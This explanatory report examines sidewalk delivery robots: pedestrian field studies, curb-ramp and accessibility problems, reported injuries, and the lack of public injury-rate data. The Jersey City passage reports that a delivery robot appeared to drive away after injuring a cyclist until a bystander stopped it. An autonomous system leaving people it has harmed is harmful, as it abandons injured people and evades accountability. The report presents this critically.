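It is fair to ask whether delivery robots are safer than cars, since cars kill people and 5 mph robots very rarely could, but the pilot covered too few miles to answer that by counting injuries. If people would otherwise have traveled the 30,000 miles the robots covered in 2025, 90% of them by car, the robots saved 27,000 miles of driving, about what two or three American cars do in a year. Going by federal crash statistics, traffic injures roughly 75 people per 100 million miles, so that driving would have injured 0.02 people. The robots injured at least one, though a single disputed accident proves little about the true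 rate, and some car injuries are far worse than a cut eyelid. At its 2025 pace, the fleet would need about 44 years to cover the distance in which average traffic injures one person.

The companies' claims about jobs also weaken their argument that robots take cars off the road. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Axios that the robots would complement human drivers, not replace them, and Serve says its robots free couriers for more valuable deliveries. If robots mainly carry orders that restaurants could not otherwise have delivered, they take few cars off the road. Replacing many car trips would take work from drivers. Some mixture is likely, but a robot trip cannot count in full toward both claims.

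Residents' best argument is that people on the sidewalk did not agree to the trial and cannot opt out, as customers can in the app. The companies pay for what they break, and Serve processed a claim from the person who tripped, but a wheelchair user who has to turn back at a blocked curb ramp has no claim worth filing. A wheelchair user blocked by a delivery car parked in a crosswalk has no claim worth filing either, so it is fair to compare the two nuisances. Robots add a nuisance to the sidewalk, which cars mostly leave alone, in return for a reduction in traffic too small to notice at the present scale.

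Experience elsewhere suggests that this need not lead to a ban. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, as many as it has in Chicago, a much larger city, and the Santa Monica official in charge told Next City that complaints were "pretty infrequent". Officials who manage a program may receive fewer complaints than a petition collects, but the contrast suggests that sidewalk width, weather and the way a company introduces itself make a large difference.

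The pause Robertson wants would cost the companies money and interrupt the collection of evidence just before the council needs it for its vote. His request for the city's safety and accessibility findings is much easier to grant. City departments already receive the reports every month, and the business commissioner promised "accountability and transparency" when the council approved the pilot in 2022. If the city published the reports alongside the 311 complaints and each company's mileage, residents and aldermen could compare the reports with the complaints before the vote, while the robots kept operating.

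## What studies and incident reports show about pedestrians

Researchers in several countries have filmed delivery robots on ordinary days, or walked beside them, and recorded how passersby reacted. Their evidence is less partisan than that of Chicago's petitioners or the robot companies.

### How people react

The largest count comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship started with 30 robots in 2019. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, put cameras at ten busy spots for five days in fall 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video. They measured how narrowly a robot and a person missed each other by post-encroachment time (PET), the gap between one of them leaving a spot (at t₁) and the other reaching it (at t₂):

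PET = t₂ − t₁

If a student walks over a spot 1.2 seconds after a robot has left it, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. The student walks about 1.7 m in that time. The researchers counted a PET of up to five seconds as an encounter and 1.5 seconds or less as a dangerous conflict. They found 201 encounters, 169 of them with pedestrians, and 38 of those were dangerous. In 12 cases the PET was zero, meaning the robot and the person either collided or overlapped, with part of the person's body above the robot.

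"Dangerous" is too strong a word for most of these encounters. The threshold comes partly from a Montreal study of cyclists and turning vehicles, and a near miss with a 36 kg robot at walking pace is much less serious than one with a turning vehicle. People on a busy path also often pass within 1.5 seconds of each other. Close encounters were also rare, at roughly one in every 450 passes, based on an estimate from average foot traffic that people walked past the cameras at the ten sites about 76,000 times.

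The study is more useful on who gives way. The table lists the study's pedestrian encounters alongside a much smaller set from West Hollywood, where Marohn (2025) watched 25 people encounter Serve's robots for *Navigating Shared Space*.

| Pedestrian's reaction | Northern Arizona, 169 encounters | West Hollywood, 25 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved or veered | 62% | 44% |
| Stopped or slowed | 4% | 20% |
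| Sped up | 1% | None |
| No change | 33% | 36% |

The West Hollywood sample had only 25 people, so the true share who veer there could be anywhere from 27% to 63%. Still, most people in both places adjusted their walk. Starship's robots came to a complete stop in about a third of the Arizona encounters and seldom steered around anyone, so typically the robot stopped and the person walked around it.

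In Arizona, the odds of a more serious conflict were almost six times as high when the robot reached the shared spot before the pedestrian, and about half as high when they met head-on. Marohn found that head-on meetings disrupted people most. These results are compatible because people who see a robot coming toward them have time to get out of its way. More than a third of the dangerous pedestrian conflicts in Arizona happened at a single site, where several paths crossed.

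Marohn's most worrying result is that on sidewalks less than 2 m wide, people moved aside by an average of 2 m, which must have taken some of them off the sidewalk. In crowded places, pedestrians often veered into the street.

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked alongside delivery robots in Seoul for a week in each of two districts. They gave no counts, and they describe their findings as partial because the paper mainly introduces a research method. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside first. A robot would sound a car horn or play a recorded voice asking to pass, but only when a person was in its path, not a dog, a banner or another robot. In the busier district, people hurrying along and looking straight ahead often noticed the knee-high robot only at the last moment. Office workers going to lunch complained that it was in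 the way, then patted it on the way back, so the results of an opinion survey could depend a good deal on the time of day.

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recorded about 12 hours of video while following Starship's robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Most people barely looked at the robots. One pedestrian interrupted a walk to press a crossing button for one. The researchers concluded that people on the street effectively grant the robots passage. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes the same accommodation in earlier fieldwork from Europe, the United States and South Korea.

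Some people help the robots past obstacles. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) spent 25 hours observing Kiwibot's 2021 pilot in Pittsburgh for *Sharing the Sidewalk*. They saw a woman lift a robot out of a crack and a worker raise a vacuum hose so that another could roll under it. They saw no collisions or near misses, but the pilot's routes had few pedestrians. Problems arose indirectly, when children crowded around a robot and dogs barked at it. One woman stepped into the road to keep her two dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

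Robot companies cannot count on passersby to help. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that was unsure how to proceed, 29 passersby stepped in over 15.5 hours. The researchers' traffic counts imply that about 13,000 people walked by.

Stockholm had received barely any complaints about Starship's delivery robots by March 2026, according to VTI (2026), Sweden's national transport research institute. The robots have delivered groceries there for the app Foodora since spring 2025. But only five of them were in the City of Stockholm itself, and Starship is a partner in the research project. The one reported problem was congestion outside the warehouse where the robots park. A larger fleet could be harder to manage because Swedish law has no category for delivery robots. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*,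 point out that if the city banned the robots' present legal class from very narrow sidewalks, it would also ban motorbikes there.

### Curb ramps, canes and guide dogs

Most people can get around a robot with one extra step, but someone in a wheelchair may not be able to, especially at a curb ramp, the short slope between the sidewalk and a crossing.

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a graduate student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a street in her wheelchair when a Starship robot blocked the ramp she needed, leaving her in the road with the light about to change. After she complained publicly, the university paused Starship's tests.

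Even a small robot can block a wheelchair on a curb ramp. American accessibility standards have long allowed ramps as narrow as 36 inches (91 cm). A Kiwibot, one of the smaller delivery robots, is 45 cm wide, so if it stands at the edge of such a ramp it leaves 46 cm, and a wheelchair needs about 65 cm. A person on foot can step over the curb on either side, which is perhaps 15 cm high, but most wheelchairs cannot climb it.

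Robots are also especially likely to stop at ramps. On many streets they need the same ramps as wheelchairs, and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes robots and people with mobility disabilities as facing similar difficulties on sidewalks. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes robots that stalled at ramps or could not cross before the signal changed. Starship promises that its robots will not cross when uncertain, so they wait at the curb, where a wheelchair user coming the other way has to leave the road. A robot could wait a meter or two back from the ramp, since its map already marks where each crossing begins. It would have a poorer view of traffic from there, but it could move forward once the ramp was clear.

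A wheelchair user whom Weinberg and colleagues interviewed in Pittsburgh gave Kiwibot's robots five out of five for safety. She liked that they stopped for anything in their way and "won't move again until the other thing has moved." That rule protects her in the middle of a sidewalk, but on a ramp it can leave her and the robot each waiting for the other to move.

The man who collided with a Serve robot in West Hollywood in September 2025 was riding a mobility scooter, which, like a wheelchair, cannot move sideways. Robots that stop suddenly are a particular problem for these riders. If a scooter is following a robot at 6 km/h and its rider takes a second to react, then brakes gently at 2 meters per second squared, the scooter needs 2.4 m to stop. The robot, braking firmly, needs 0.3 m. A rider less than about 2 m behind will hit the robot even if it works as designed.

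A blind pedestrian's white cane sweeps the ground about a meter ahead, so it detects a stationary robot only at close range. If the person walks at 1.2 m/s and the robot approaches at 6 km/h, they close that meter in about a third of a second, so the robot has to do nearly all the avoiding. The cane will also miss a thin flag at face height. Guide dogs learn to lead their owners around obstacles, but a robot that moves, stops and moves again is harder to steer around than a trash can, and the dog cannot tell its owner what is there. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, found accessibility, safety and privacy problems around service robots.

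Starship's robots chirp when they are close to somebody, which could help. Gehrke and colleagues warn that the chirp may come too late for a cyclist or wheelchair user moving faster than a pedestrian. A constant sound would give more warning, but residents would hear it all day.

Field studies probably understate all these problems because they record only the people who happen to pass. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone using a cane or wheelchair during the Pittsburgh pilot. But they heard from the local task force on disabilities, which objected to a rule that gave companies up to an hour to move a scooter blocking the sidewalk. Los Angeles' rules for delivery robots also use one hour as the threshold between idle and parked robots, which is a long wait for someone who needs a ramp if a robot is blocking it.

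### Injuries outside Chicago

The public record of injuries is a handful of news reports and legal claims. In 2026 a woman in Tempe, Arizona, sued Starship over an incident in fall 2023. She alleges that a robot knocked her down while she was working as an attendant at an Arizona State University parking garage, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that she alleges the robot struck her repeatedly. A complaint gives only one side, and the robot's recordings, if Starship kept them, would be the best evidence.

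In October 2025 an Avride robot delivering for Uber Eats collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane. The cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone and planned to sue Uber and Avride, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource center for walking and cycling. The robot appeared to drive away until a bystander stopped it. Avride says its robots can handle most situations without continuous oversight, which may be true of driving but does not cover what a robot should do after it injures someone.

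A similar dispute followed the October 2026 collision between a Starship robot and a bus in Tallinn. The bus operator alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. According to The Machine Record, Starship replied that its data showed the robot had gone to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

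The number of people hurt in Tallinn is uncertain. The bus operator said up to nine, but *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported nine.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Neither the number of injuries nor the distance the robots travel is public, so outsiders can't calculate an injury rate. Federal crash reporting covers road vehicles, and state laws such as Virginia's do not require sidewalk robot companies to report collisions. Chicago requires reports, but most cities with robots do not. Injuries usually become known when the victim contacts a reporter or a lawyer, so minor ones mostly go unrecorded.

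There is also no agreed definition of an incident. Kiwibot's pilots in four American cities, including Pittsburgh, covered 3,000 trips without a reported pedestrian safety incident, according to Cities Today. But Weinberg and colleagues list 17 incidents in Pittsburgh alone, including a robot's collision with a seated café customer, who perhaps was not counted as a pedestrian. In at least 13 of the 17, people attacked or vandalized the robot. The number of trips is also unclear. Weinberg and colleagues give 1,400 simulated deliveries and nine real ones in Pittsburgh, while another account gives 972 and four.

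If news reports and court papers showed ten injuries involving a company's robots, the injury rate would depend on how far the robots had driven and how many other injuries were never made public.

| Distance driven | Rate if all injuries came to light | Rate if one in ten did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 10 per million km | 100 per million km |
| 20 million km | 0.5 per million km | 5 per million km |

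Starship's robots had driven about 20 million km by the end of 2025, and Coco claims more than a million miles (1.6 million km). American road traffic injures about 0.5 people per million km. Ten robot injuries would match that rate over 20 million km, but would be 20 times that rate over 1 million km. Chance matters less than distance, because ten observed injuries are consistent with a true average of roughly 5 to 18.

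Only the companies know how far their robots travel, and they choose when to publish those figures. A regulator could fix this by requiring every company to report its monthly mileage, any contact with a person, any fall, and any time a robot blocked a ramp or crossing for more than, say, 30 seconds. This would cost little because the robots already record where they are and when they stop.

### Harms that low energy does not prevent

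A sidewalk robot has so little kinetic energy that it is very unlikely to cause the crushing impact that kills pedestrians hit by cars. The Jersey City robots weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and travel at up to 5 mph, so their kinetic energy is at most 62 J.

Most of the energy in a fall comes from the person falling. When a 70 kg adult trips and their center of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 J, nine times the robot's kinetic energy. Tripping over a stationary robot can therefore cause an injury that needs stitches, as in Chicago, or break an older person's hip. A bicycle and rider weighing 90 kg together have about 1,400 J at 20 km/h, which is probably why a collision with a small robot could break a cyclist's collarbone.

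Traffic can also endanger pedestrians, as it did the bus passengers in Tallinn. People who step into the road to get around a robot, or who cannot leave the road because one is in the way, are exposed to cars, and the robot's low weight and speed do not protect them.

Making robots lighter or slower would prevent few of the injuries on record. Keeping them off ramps and out of narrow passages and bike lanes would prevent more. Gehrke and colleagues suggest routes with fewer busy path crossings and enough width to overtake a slow walker.

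### Car trips and sidewalk data

Robots could make streets safer for pedestrians by replacing cars, but the evidence for this is thin. VTI reported in March 2026 that a trial in Helsingborg, where vans bring parcels to a transfer point and robots take them to the door, significantly reduced costs, energy use and emissions. The final report was not yet out, and VTI gave no figures. NJDOT BPRC cites a study that found best-case savings of 57% in operating costs and 42% in energy. Neither result shows how many cars the robots took off the road.

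Streetsblog USA's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022) reported doubts that robots would reduce driving without careful planning. In 2026, Pelikan and Rudmark's team in Stockholm, which includes Starship and the city, still listed whether robots reduce car traffic as an open question. On a campus like Northern Arizona's, many customers would probably have walked to the dining hall otherwise, so their deliveries add a robot to the path without saving a car trip. Researchers could compare courier trips in a neighborhood before and after robots arrive, but they would need order data from the delivery apps.

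The other possible benefit is a detailed record of sidewalk conditions. Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, sent a small robot on 101 trips around a Stockholm campus between September 2024 and March 2025. Its camera and other sensors measured the width and unevenness of the sidewalk and the number and speed of pedestrians. People walked more slowly and less steadily where the path was narrow, rough or crowded, and the robot's speed closely followed theirs. A city could use such data to decide where to widen sidewalks. But the researchers drove the robot by hand, for safety, so the study shows that the sensors work but not that a delivery fleet could collect the same data on its rounds.

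Data from a delivery fleet would also miss the worst sidewalks, because the robots avoid them. Kiwibot found much of Pittsburgh's Garfield neighborhood too difficult while mapping it, before deliveries began, so a city that wants data on such sidewalks should ask for the mapping records as well as the daily service records. According to NJDOT BPRC, delivery pilots do not appear to share sidewalk data with cities, although companies promote data sharing when they propose pilots.

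A city can check its sidewalks for accessibility problems without delivery robots. In July and August 2026, Hoboken, next to Jersey City, planned to use other robots to survey its sidewalks and curb ramps, under rules that barred them from storing personal information.
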